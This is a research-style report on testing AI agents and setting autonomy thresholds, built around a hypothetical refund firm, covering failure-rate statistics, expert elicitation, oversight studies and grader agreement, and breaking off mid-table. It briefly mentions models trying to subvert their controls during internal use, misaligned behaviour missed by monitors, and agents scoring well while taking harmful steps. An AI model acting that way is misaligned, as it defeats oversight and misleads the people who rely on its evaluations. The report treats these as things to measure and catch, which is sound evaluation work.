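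Some harms require an agent to complete several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where a tester starts the agent at each step ten times and it always fails. If every failure in use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record is enough to show that its chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record shows this for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in use than from the tester's prepared starting points, and the test doesn't check this assumption. The refund firm should therefore find out whether a fraudster can resume a half-finished claim or has to start again.

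### The limits that testing can support

The table gives the number of trials needed for a range of limits at 95% confidence. The last column assumes that the refund firm collects the trials in shadow mode from its 10,000 real decisions a month.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed | Time to collect the failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|
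| 5% | 59 | 93 | A few hours |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | About a day |
| 0.25% | 1,197 | 1,896 | 4 days |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | About 9,490 | 18 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 | 3 months |
| 1 in 120,000 | About 359,000 | About 569,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million | 25 years |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About 4.7 billion | 25,000 years |

For a firm of this size, testing alone can show that an agent meets a limit as low as about one in 10,000. Somebody has to check every decision, which at 50p each would cost about £3,000 for the 0.05% limit and £15,000 for a limit of one in 10,000. If the developer replaces the model every four months, the count has to start again each time, so three months is close to the longest useful test.

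A large developer could show that an agent meets a stricter limit, perhaps one failure in a million, if it had millions of different realistic cases and a reliable automatic way to grade them, but few kinds of office work have both.

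## How can expert judgement be tested where failure data are missing?

Experts can estimate failure rates that nobody can measure, and a firm can test those experts on similar questions with known answers. The test can show which experts tend to be overconfident, but it can't prove that a forecast about a rare harm is right. The refund firm might need such forecasts for a new agent with no record, or for wrong payments above £1,000, which an unreviewed agent is allowed to make in at most one in 120,000 decisions.

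### Collecting the estimates

Structured expert elicitation is a formal way to collect experts' estimates and their uncertainty. Nuclear safety analysts did much to develop it. For NUREG-1150, a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*). Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, list the principles behind the elicitation, including choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases and documenting the results fully.

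Few firms could afford anything on that scale, but the basic procedure also works with a handful of people. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version called the IDEA protocol:

1. The analyst defines a quantity that somebody could in principle measure, and gives every expert the same evidence.
2. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies in the range.
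3. The experts compare answers and discuss them, to clear up ambiguities and share evidence. They don't have to agree.
4. Each expert privately revises the estimate, and the analyst combines the results mathematically.

The expert's range is important because a best guess of five wrong payments might come with a range of four to six or of zero to 100.

### Cooke's classical model

A panel can follow this procedure carefully and still be wrong. The classical model, devised by the statistician Roger Cooke, therefore adds seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't. For refund agents, a seed question might be how many wrong payments auditors found in 10,000 decisions by another company's agent. The expert answers with three numbers. The true value should fall below the first 5% of the time, below the second 50% of the time, and below the third 95%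 of the time.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The model first scores the expert's statistical accuracy, which is how well the true answers fit those probabilities. It measures the mismatch over N questions as:

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p)

Here s is the share of true answers that fell in a band, p is the share that should have fallen there, and the sum runs over the four bands. The accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would show a mismatch at least this large by chance, calculated using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

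The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges:

I = Σ p ln(p ÷ r)

For each question, r is the share of a common background range that the band covers, and the model averages I over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy times their informativeness. Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.

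Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. Expert A gives wide ranges, and Expert B gives narrow ones that often miss:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each band, lowest to highest | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Accuracy score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Typical answer, on a background range of 0 to 100 | 10, 30, 70 | 35, 40, 45 |
| Informativeness | 0.29 | 1.76 |
| Accuracy × informativeness | 0.24 | 0.003 |
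| Weight without a cut-off | 98.7% | 1.3% |

B is six times as informative as A but gets almost no weight, because accuracy scores vary far more than informativeness does.

The experts then forecast how many wrong payments the firm's agent will make in 10,000 unreviewed refunds. A answers 2, 8 and 24, and B answers 1, 2 and 4. If the firm spreads the probability evenly within each band, as Cooke's model does, A's answer implies about a 73% chance of more than five wrong payments, and B's implies about 5%. The combined chance is 39% with equal weights and 72% with Cooke's weights.

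The seed questions should come from different agents and firms. Calleo (2026) shows in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that related questions make good experts score poorly, because one surprise can push many answers in the same direction. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

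### Does weighting experts improve the forecast?

There is a strong case for testing experts. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of Cooke's model between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. It is less clear that weighting experts by their scores improves the combined forecast.

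In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies, which had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions each. Performance weights won in all but one study when the same questions were used to set the weights and judge the result, but this test is biased in their favour. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same criticism of an earlier result, in which performance weights won in 44 of 45 cases. To avoid this bias, Colson and Cooke also set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times.

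The performance-weighted forecasts did better overall than the equally weighted ones because they were about twice as informative, though their statistical accuracy was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss of accuracy small, since accuracy scores often differ by several orders of magnitude within a panel. It may matter more to a firm setting a safety limit, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the outcomes the firm most wants to avoid.

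Other researchers left out one seed question at a time and got weaker results. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen found performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40. Cooke objects that leaving out a question on which an expert did well lowers that expert's weight in the test on that question. The objection seems right, but Cooke devised the model and co-wrote the main study in its favour. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites several comparisons in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse.

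All these comparisons rely on seed questions, because researchers rarely get to observe the quantities they wanted to know. The refund firm could calculate its forecast both ways. If the answers differ as much as 39% and 72%, it should look at why the experts disagree before it relies on either.

### Panels on AI

Several recent panels have tried to turn AI benchmark scores into probabilities of harm, which is close to what an autonomy framework needs. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) showed experts the hardest hacking task that a hypothetical AI model could solve. The experts then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware, assuming the chance was 25% without it. Of 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers dropped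 two experts who had misread the questions. The estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

Much of the spread came from a split between two discussion groups. For the fourth of the five tasks, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second group thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about messy real attacks. Everyone had the same evidence, so more scores of the same kind would probably not have resolved the disagreement. Discussion had also brought the estimates within each group closer together, but around different answers, which shows that agreement within a panel is weak evidence of accuracy.

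For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. A single attack scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large. The researchers weighted all the experts equally and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

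Asking only one expert would hide much of the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. But a large panel can also be wrong. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected 272 experts' estimates of how severe various harms would be over five years, and nobody can score them yet.

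#### Forecasts with known outcomes

The best check so far comes from biology. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI help would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, were closest at 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but even the closest group's median was about three times the actual rate.

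Experts have made the opposite mistake about some benchmark scores, predicting them too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the source of the hacking tasks in the malware study.

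Superforecasters aren't always the best choice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than any other group. A good record on one subject is therefore limited evidence of accuracy on another, so the seed questions used to test experts should be as close as possible to the question they are needed to answer.

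AI models can also serve as panellists, at much lower cost. Lorenz and Fritz had panels of AI models predict various agents' scores on three hacking benchmarks. With two leading models, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98, but the panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The panels also saw other agents' scores on the same benchmark, while someone forecasting a new kind of harm would have no comparable data.

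*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, describes the growing use of expert elicitation as partly a way to compensate for weak evaluations. If so, some of the money for an expert panel might be better spent on a more realistic test.

### A question for an agent framework

The refund firm could ask its panel, "Of 10,000 unreviewed refunds by an agent passing this test, how many will be wrong?" It would need to specify the test, the mix of claims (including attempted fraud), and who decides whether a payment was wrong. Experts in the malware study wanted to know whether the model could solve a task once or consistently, and they made slightly different assumptions when they answered. The firm should also specify an agent picked at random from those that pass, or some experts will picture the best one and others the worst.

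Asking "What pass rate should an agent need before it works without review?" is simpler but much less useful, because the answer combines an estimate with a value judgement. Suppose two experts both answer 99%. One expects such an agent to make two wrong payments in 10,000 decisions and would accept no more. The other expects 20 and would accept that many. Their estimates differ tenfold, and the firm couldn't discover this by comparing "99%" with its payment records. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists value judgements separately from estimates in its work on elicitation, and covers only judgements in the form of probability distributions. Knowing a lot about agents doesn't give someone special authority over how many wrong payments a firm or its customers should tolerate.

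To get a threshold, the firm can ask for a forecast at several test results. The answers might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Pass rate in the test | Wrong payments in 10,000: median forecast | 95% chance of no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 300 |
| 99% | 15 | 80 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 20 |

If managers tolerate five wrong payments and go by the median, they should require 99.9%. If they want to be 95% sure of staying within five, none of these results is good enough, and the firm should keep its reviewers. Managers must decide how sure they want to be, which is another value judgement. The firm should also shuffle the order of the questions, because some participants in the malware study felt pushed to raise their estimate with each harder task.

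### Updating the forecast

Once the agent has a record, the firm can combine it with the forecast. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for this, with expert judgement as the starting estimate. The arithmetic is easy if the firm represents the forecast as a beta distribution, as Murray and colleagues did for probabilities in their nine-expert study. Expert A's answer of 2, 8 and 24 is then worth about as much as having seen two wrong payments in 2,000 decisions:

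updated rate = (2 + wrong payments found) ÷ (2,000 + decisions checked)

Before any data are collected, the estimate from expert judgement is ten wrong payments per 10,000 decisions, with a 74% chance that the true rate is above the firm's limit of five. If the firm then checks 10,000 decisions and finds three wrong payments, the estimate falls to about 4.2 and the chance of being over the limit falls to 29%. If it finds 20, the estimate rises to about 18.

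An overconfident forecast takes much longer to correct. Expert B's answer of 1, 2 and 4 carries as much weight as data showing about six wrong payments in 28,000 decisions. After 20 wrong payments in 10,000 observed decisions, the estimate based on B's forecast would still be only about seven per 10,000. The firm could guard against this by limiting how many decisions any forecast can count for.

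For wrong payments above £1,000, the forecast will matter for much longer, because the firm would need about three years of decisions without such a payment to show that its agent meets the limit.

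## What studies would be needed to set the requirements?

Five studies would supply most of the missing numbers. The most important would compare agents' test scores with their later failures at work, because without it nobody can justify a test threshold. The other four would measure how much harm people prevent at each autonomy level, how often deployed agents cause harm, how well human staff do the same work, and how much help an agent needs to reach a set standard.

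| Study | What it estimates | Unit | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | Effect of human involvement | Case or reviewer | Same agent and mix of cases at different levels | Uncaught harmful failures, catch rate, staff time |
| Assisted evaluation | Least help the agent needs | Test task | Rounds with increasing help | Pass rate or harmful failure rate |
| Human baseline | Harm without the agent | Case | Staff and agent on the same cases | Harmful failures by severity |
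| Cohort of deployments | Failure rates in use | Deployment, month by month | Different levels and kinds of work | Harmful failures per decision |
| Linked test scores | Harm to expect at each test score | Agent version in one deployment | High and low scorers | Later harmful failures per decision |

### Why not compare agents already at work?

Companies already run agents at high and low autonomy levels, but comparing the agents' records would not isolate the effect of autonomy, because managers usually give agents more autonomy on easier work.

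Suppose the refund agent makes a wrong payment on 0.1% of routine refunds and 5% of complicated claims, and reviewers catch 80% of both. Managers send most of the complicated claims to reviewers. A year's 120,000 decisions might look like this:

| Uncaught wrong payments | No review | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Routine refunds | 100 in 100,000 (0.1%) | 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) |
| Complicated claims | 50 in 1,000 (5%) | 140 in 14,000 (1%) |
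| All decisions | 150 in 101,000 (0.15%) | 141 in 19,000 (0.74%) |

In the bottom row, unreviewed decisions look five times safer than reviewed ones, even though review removes 80% of the wrong payments of each type. If managers relied on that row and stopped reviewing, wrong payments would rise from 291 to 855 a year.

Comparing claims of similar complexity solves the problem here, but only because the records show which claims were complicated. A manager who sends a claim for review because it looks odd may not record the reason. Wang and colleagues found that agents' success rates drop sharply as tasks get more complex, even in software engineering, where agents do best, so differences in difficulty can have a large effect. The bias can also run the other way, because a careless firm might both leave its agent unsupervised and set it up badly.

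### Randomising the level

Random assignment removes this bias. The firm would randomly send each incoming refund to full review or no review, and auditors would check both groups without knowing which was which. Many companies already use random assignment in A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. These teams could randomize the amount of human review in the same way.

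For one-step decisions like refunds, the firm may not need an unreviewed group. Auditors who check a random sample of fully reviewed refunds can see both what the agent proposed and what the reviewer let through, which gives them the agent's failure rate and the reviewer's catch rate. Randomly assigning tasks to reviewed and unreviewed groups matters more when people change the work as it goes along. If an engineer corrects a coding agent's plan in the first hour, auditors can't tell from the record what the agent would have done by the fifth hour without that correction.

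Sometimes the firm should randomise reviewers instead of cases. Someone who reviews every refund may become less careful than someone who checks one in ten, and the firm would only see this if each person kept the same review rate for months.

If the agent proposes 50 wrong payments in 10,000 decisions, about 3,000 refunds per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between no review and review that catches 80% of them. Telling an 80% catch rate from a 60% one would take about 23,500 refunds per group, or nearly five months of the firm's work. Auditing both groups at 50p a check would cost about £23,500. About 80 planted errors per group would be enough for the same comparison, provided that they resemble real ones. All these figures rise if errors cluster by reviewer.

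The main bias is that people who know they are in a trial may take more care than usual. The closest existing example is probably Yan's comparison of groups with different approval rules, but it was a short simulation in which nobody could lose real money.

A trial like this deliberately lets some errors through, which is hard to defend if they harm customers. The refund firm could hold unreviewed payments for a day while auditors check them, and count the wrong ones instead of paying them. That wouldn't work for an agent that talks to customers live. Such trials should start with reversible actions and stop at a loss agreed beforehand. If a firm was about to remove review for everyone, removing it for a random half would expose fewer people to errors, but this doesn't justify a trial at a firm that would otherwise have kept its reviewers. The reviewers are also subjects of the experiment,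 and need the same protection from punishment as in a habituation test.

### How much help does the agent need?

Feng and colleagues sketch an assisted evaluation in which a standby user, who can be a person or another AI agent, helps the agent being tested and logs that help. The tester then uses the log to determine the agent's autonomy level. Testing an agent that needs the most help would take five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and adjusting from there.

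Each round gives the agent another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the threshold is 95 passes in 100 tasks and the agent's true pass rate is 92%. The agent then has an 18% chance of passing any one round. Even if the help made no difference, the agent would have a 63% chance of passing at least one of five rounds, and the tester would credit the help for the pass. Repeating the successful round on new tasks would catch most of these lucky passes.

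A second bias comes from reusing tasks. By the third round, the standby user has watched the agent fail the same task twice and knows where to look. Each round therefore needs new tasks or new people.

To set a requirement, the tester should also measure the rate of uncaught harmful failures instead of the pass rate, which takes a much larger study. Showing that this rate is below 1% takes 299 tasks without such a failure. If each task takes an hour to supervise, one round of testing would take an engineer about two months. Using an AI as the supervisor would save that time, but it would probably catch different errors from the people who will supervise the agent in practice.

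The nearest existing example is the step-based method of Wang and colleagues, who suggest splitting a task into simpler pieces when an agent falls short. This may take fewer resources than adding supervision.

### Measuring the staff

If an agent must do no worse than staff, someone has to measure how well staff do. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, only 39% of teams compared their agents with existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

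The refund firm would give staff and the agent the same cases, with staff under their normal workload, and auditors would judge the decisions without knowing who made them. If an audit of 10,000 staff decisions found 12 wrong payments, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6 and 21 per 10,000. An audit of 50,000 decisions would estimate that rate to within about 25%.

Old records are cheaper, but they contain only the errors that somebody noticed, so comparing them with the results of a thoroughly audited agent would make the agent look worse than it is. Staff who know about the audit may be unusually careful, which would also make the agent look worse by comparison. The blind grading in O'Sullivan and colleagues' cardiology trial is a good model, though a baseline for autonomy would also need results from the AI working alone.

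### Giving incidents a denominator

A cohort study would enrol deployments before anything goes wrong and follow them. Each month, every firm would report how many decisions its agent made, how many of those decisions people reviewed, and how many harmful failures it found at each level of severity.

The firms would need shared definitions. Hsu and colleagues list what identifies a deployment, including the model version, the tools, the access rights, the operating environment and the date. They also sort actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents, mainly by how hard the action is to undo. These classes could help firms grade severity in the same way. Their programme starts by checking whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words.

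Researchers can record part of an agent's autonomy level with little effort by reading its code. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), three people scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, without running any of them. Their overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well about human involvement (0.65) but poorly about which actions the agent could take (0.30). Reading the code also can't show whether the person who approves an action has read it, so the cohort would also need approval logs.

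Pooling data across firms is most useful for rare harms. If an agent causes a certain serious harm once in a million decisions, the refund firm would wait about eight years on average to see one case. A hundred similar firms would together see about 12 a year, enough to estimate the rate at between roughly 0.5 and 1.7 per million. That range assumes the failures are independent, which may not hold if all the firms use the same model, because one fault could cause several of the 12.

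Firms miss some failures and may not want to report others. Independent auditors could check 500 random decisions per firm each month, at a cost of about £300,000 a year for 100 firms. This would correct the count of common failures, but not of one-in-a-million ones. Firms that volunteer may also be more careful than others. If a firm shuts its agent down after a disaster, its data must stay in the results, or they will cover only the agents that survived. The closest precedent is from drones, where Franken and colleagues pooled flights and flyaways from 41 operators.

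Keeping the records confidential is harder than agreeing on definitions. An independent body could collect the records and publish only combined totals, because publishing each firm's failure rate with a confidence interval would let competitors estimate how many decisions its agent makes. For records that can't leave the firm, Hsu and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint that helps outsiders verify later that nobody has altered the data.

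### Linking test scores to harm

If firms in the cohort also recorded each agent's test scores before deployment, researchers could plot the harm agents caused after deployment against their scores and fit a threshold to the results.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) makes the related proposal of judging agent evaluations by their predictive validity, defined as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tasks in a test and their ranks on tasks outside it. The paper sets out a research agenda and acknowledges that much of it is untested. Predicting ranks would help a buyer choose between agents, but to justify a threshold, the study has to predict the failure rate itself. If every agent failed ten times as often at work as in the test, the ranks would match perfectly and a limit copied from the test would be ten times too lax.

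The study also needs agents that did badly in the test. Firms mostly deploy agents that passed, so a study of ordinary deployments might include no agents that scored below 95%, and couldn't show whether a score of 90% would have been good enough. Researchers could deploy some of the weaker agents under full review and have auditors count the harmful actions the agents propose. Reviewers would miss some of these actions, so this is suitable only where the harm would be small or reversible.

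The choice of test also matters. For *AlphaEval* (2026), researchers worked with companies that use agents in their core business to turn the companies' requirements into automated tests. Tests built this way would probably predict failures better than general benchmarks, because real tasks often have unstated constraints that outsiders don't know about. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent can get a high score while taking harmful or dangerous steps that a check of the final result doesn't detect. Researchers should therefore keep the full logs, in case the best warning sign is something the test didn't score.

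With 30 deployments, a measured correlation of 0.5 between score and harm would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7. With 100, the range would be about 0.3 to 0.6. Because models change quickly, the researchers should also fit the relationship on one generation of agents and check whether it holds for the next.

### What can outsiders measure now?

Most of the necessary data belong to companies, but outsiders have recently gained more access to AI developers. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess risks from agents used inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as announced in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees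 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
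- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Some of this work comes close to the studies above. METR can search the training records itself, so it might be able to estimate what share of the bad behaviour OpenAI's monitors catch, though this would be a catch rate for software rather than for human reviewers. Apollo Research could calculate a rate of subversion attempts if OpenAI told it how many sessions were covered. Transluce's work is relevant to whether a test measures what it should, which is part of what a linking study needs.

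But OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, not ordinary mistakes in its customers' deployments. A developer also can't tell which of the refund firm's payments were wrong, because only the firm and its customers have that information. A cohort study would need similar access to the companies that use agents.

The terms are restrictive too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models and doesn't have access comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticises the assessors'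 narrow scopes and lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might well mention near-misses that never reach a formal report. OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Redaction may be the biggest obstacle to these studies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that the redactions had affected its evidence, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. This openness is valuable, but nobody can check a failure rate if the number of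 failures or the number of opportunities is secret. Before starting a study meant to support a requirement, researchers should get the company's agreement to publish both numbers and the definition of a failure.

### Which studies would settle the most?

Ranked by how much they would settle, the studies come out as follows:

1. Linking test scores to later failures would settle whether a test threshold can control harm at all, and roughly where to put it.
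2. The cohort would establish how often deployed agents cause harm, including harms too rare for one firm to measure.
3. The randomised comparison would show how much harm human involvement prevents, and therefore how far the failure limits for different levels should differ.
4. The human baseline would give a defensible starting point for tolerable harm, though people could still disagree about whether the staff's record was good enough.
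5. Assisted evaluation would show how much help an agent needs in a test, which may not match what it needs at work.

The cohort has to start first, because the linking study depends on its failure counts. The refund firm doesn't have to wait for either. It could audit a random sample of its reviewed refunds next month to get a first estimate of its own agent's failure rate and its reviewers' catch rate.

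## How should a proposed threshold be validated before use?

A threshold is valid if agents that meet it cause no more than the tolerable harm in use, and agents that miss it would have caused more. Showing that an agent passes does not validate the threshold, because an agent can pass without gaming the test, under an independent assessor, and still cause too much harm if the pass mark was too low or the test missed important failures. No published autonomy framework seems to have been fully validated this way, but a firm can do several parts of the validation cheaply before an agent starts work.

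### False grants and false refusals

Imagine that 100 agents take a test with a pass mark of 95%, and that all of them then work without review for a year, whether they passed or not. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Caused tolerable harm | Caused too much harm |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 | 8 (false grants) |
| Failed | 10 (false refusals) | 22 |

The threshold sorted 82 of the 100 agents correctly. A firm that buys an agent with a pass will care more that 8 of the 68 passes, or 12%, were false grants. That share depends on how many of the tested agents are too harmful. If 70 of the 100 were too harmful instead of 30, and the test was just as good at telling them apart, about 42% of the passes would be false grants. A threshold that works for established vendors may therefore work badly for a weaker group.

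Suppose raising the pass mark to 97% would reduce false grants from eight to three but increase false refusals from 10 to 25. This would be an improvement only if a false grant does more than three times as much damage as a false refusal.

Firms normally see later outcomes only for agents that passed the threshold. Learning how agents that failed it would have performed requires a study that includes them and links test scores to later harm. Other checks need much less data and can expose a bad threshold, but they can't prove that a threshold is good.

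### Can the test detect failures?

A tester can plant known faults in an agent and see whether the test catches them. Tuan and Sanyal wrote 25 faults into the instructions of agents for banking, insurance and other regulated work. One fault changed the limit in a Vietnamese banking agent's overdue-loan rule from 10 days to 30. They compared four ways of having a language model write 30-scenario test suites.

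On average, 55% to 64% of the faults had a scenario that looked capable of exposing them, but when the researchers ran the scenarios, the suites caught only 40% to 57%. The method that covered the most regulations caught the fewest faults, so broad coverage is weak evidence that a test will detect a mistake.

These results show that a 95% pass mark can let through an agent with a serious fault. The suite would miss a single serious fault about half the time, and repeating it wouldn't help if no scenario triggers the fault. Even if the suite detects the fault, the agent can still pass, because failing one scenario in 30 gives a score of 96.7%. The tester should therefore report the share of planted faults caught alongside the pass rate, and set a separate limit on failures in scenarios that involve severe harm.

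A strict limit can also rest on a weak test. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposed way of certifying healthcare robots, allows no missed losses of balance by a robot that helps patients into a wheelchair. But the robot is tested on only 15 simulated losses of balance, and one that misses 18% of such events on average would have about a one in 20 chance of catching all 15. Eide and Holt acknowledge this and want operators to keep collecting evidence after deployment.

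### Do the graders agree?

If one auditor calls a refund a wrong payment and another calls it a goodwill gesture, the agent's failure rate depends on which of them the firm asked. Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Eide and Holt propose a minimum kappa of 0.70 for ordinary items and 0.80 for items that affect safety or dignity. They apply these limits to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which is much stricter than applying them to the estimate. Two graders with a measured kappa of 0.85 on evenly balanced cases would need to grade about 430 cases to meet the 0.80 limit. The limits are conventional values, and Eide and Holt don't derive them from any amount of harm.

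Kappa can be low when failures are rare, even if graders agree on nearly every case. Suppose two auditors review the same 1,000 refunds and each flags ten, with five flagged by both. They agree on 99% of refunds, but kappa is only about 0.5, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Eide and Holt treat this as a known paradox and would also report the raw counts and a second measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is also about 0.5 here, so the raw counts are more useful. They show that the auditors disagreed about ten of the 15 refunds that either of them flagged, so the low kappa is a fair warning for a firm trying to count wrong payments.

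When graders can't agree on an item, Eide and Holt remove it from the certificate and require an operational control instead. In their hypothetical example, graders reach a kappa of only 0.58 on whether the wheelchair robot preserves the patient's dignity, so a staff member must supervise that aspect of every transfer. The refund firm could similarly have a person approve all goodwill refunds.

AI graders also need to be checked. In one benchmark that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed, AI graders agreed with people on 88% to 96% of 50 tasks. A grader that is wrong on 4% to 12% of tasks makes mistakes about as often as an agent near a 95% pass mark, so its grades can't reliably show whether the agent meets that mark.

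### Does the decision survive small changes?

The tester should move the pass mark slightly, repeat the test, and count how many decisions change. In the invented example, raising the mark from 95% to 97% changes the decision for 20 of the 100 agents, so the firm would need a good reason to prefer one mark to the other.

Small test suites make decisions less stable. To meet a 95% threshold on a suite of 30 scenarios, an agent has to pass at least 29. An agent that would pass 90% of such scenarios in the long run has an 18% chance of meeting the threshold, and one that would pass 98% has a 12% chance of missing it.

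The choice of grader can matter even more. In another benchmark covered by Angelidis and colleagues, a more lenient AI judge raised scores by up to about 15 points without changing the ranking. This wouldn't affect a buyer's choice of the best agent, but 15 points is the full gap between Tuan and Sanyal's rejection and approval thresholds. In the one benchmark with repeated runs, scores varied by an average of 2.4 points between runs. A firm could treat any result within that margin of the pass mark as undecided and run more scenarios.

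### Does the threshold hold elsewhere?

The firm should set the threshold with part of its data and test it on the rest, as READY does with its confidence cut-off. When it divides the data, it should keep related cases together. Angelidis and colleagues recommend testing satellite-mapping agents on whole disasters that the developers held back, rather than on individual images, which have a lot in common when they show the same flood. For a refund threshold, the equivalent is to hold back whole firms, product lines and agents.

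Tuan and Sanyal's results show why it is worth trying other agents and models. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote scenarios by their preferred method, the suites caught 15 percentage points fewer faults than they appeared able to catch. This seemed to be a trade-off for broad coverage. But the gap was only three points with Google's Gemma, and with Alibaba's Qwen the suites caught 16 points more than expected. They therefore withdrew the claim that the trade-off was general.

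### A staged protocol

Angelidis and colleagues propose a five-stage readiness protocol for agents that map disasters for emergency services. An agent moves up one autonomy level at a time, after passing the matching stage, and moves down if it later fails.

| Stage | Setting | What the service measures | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
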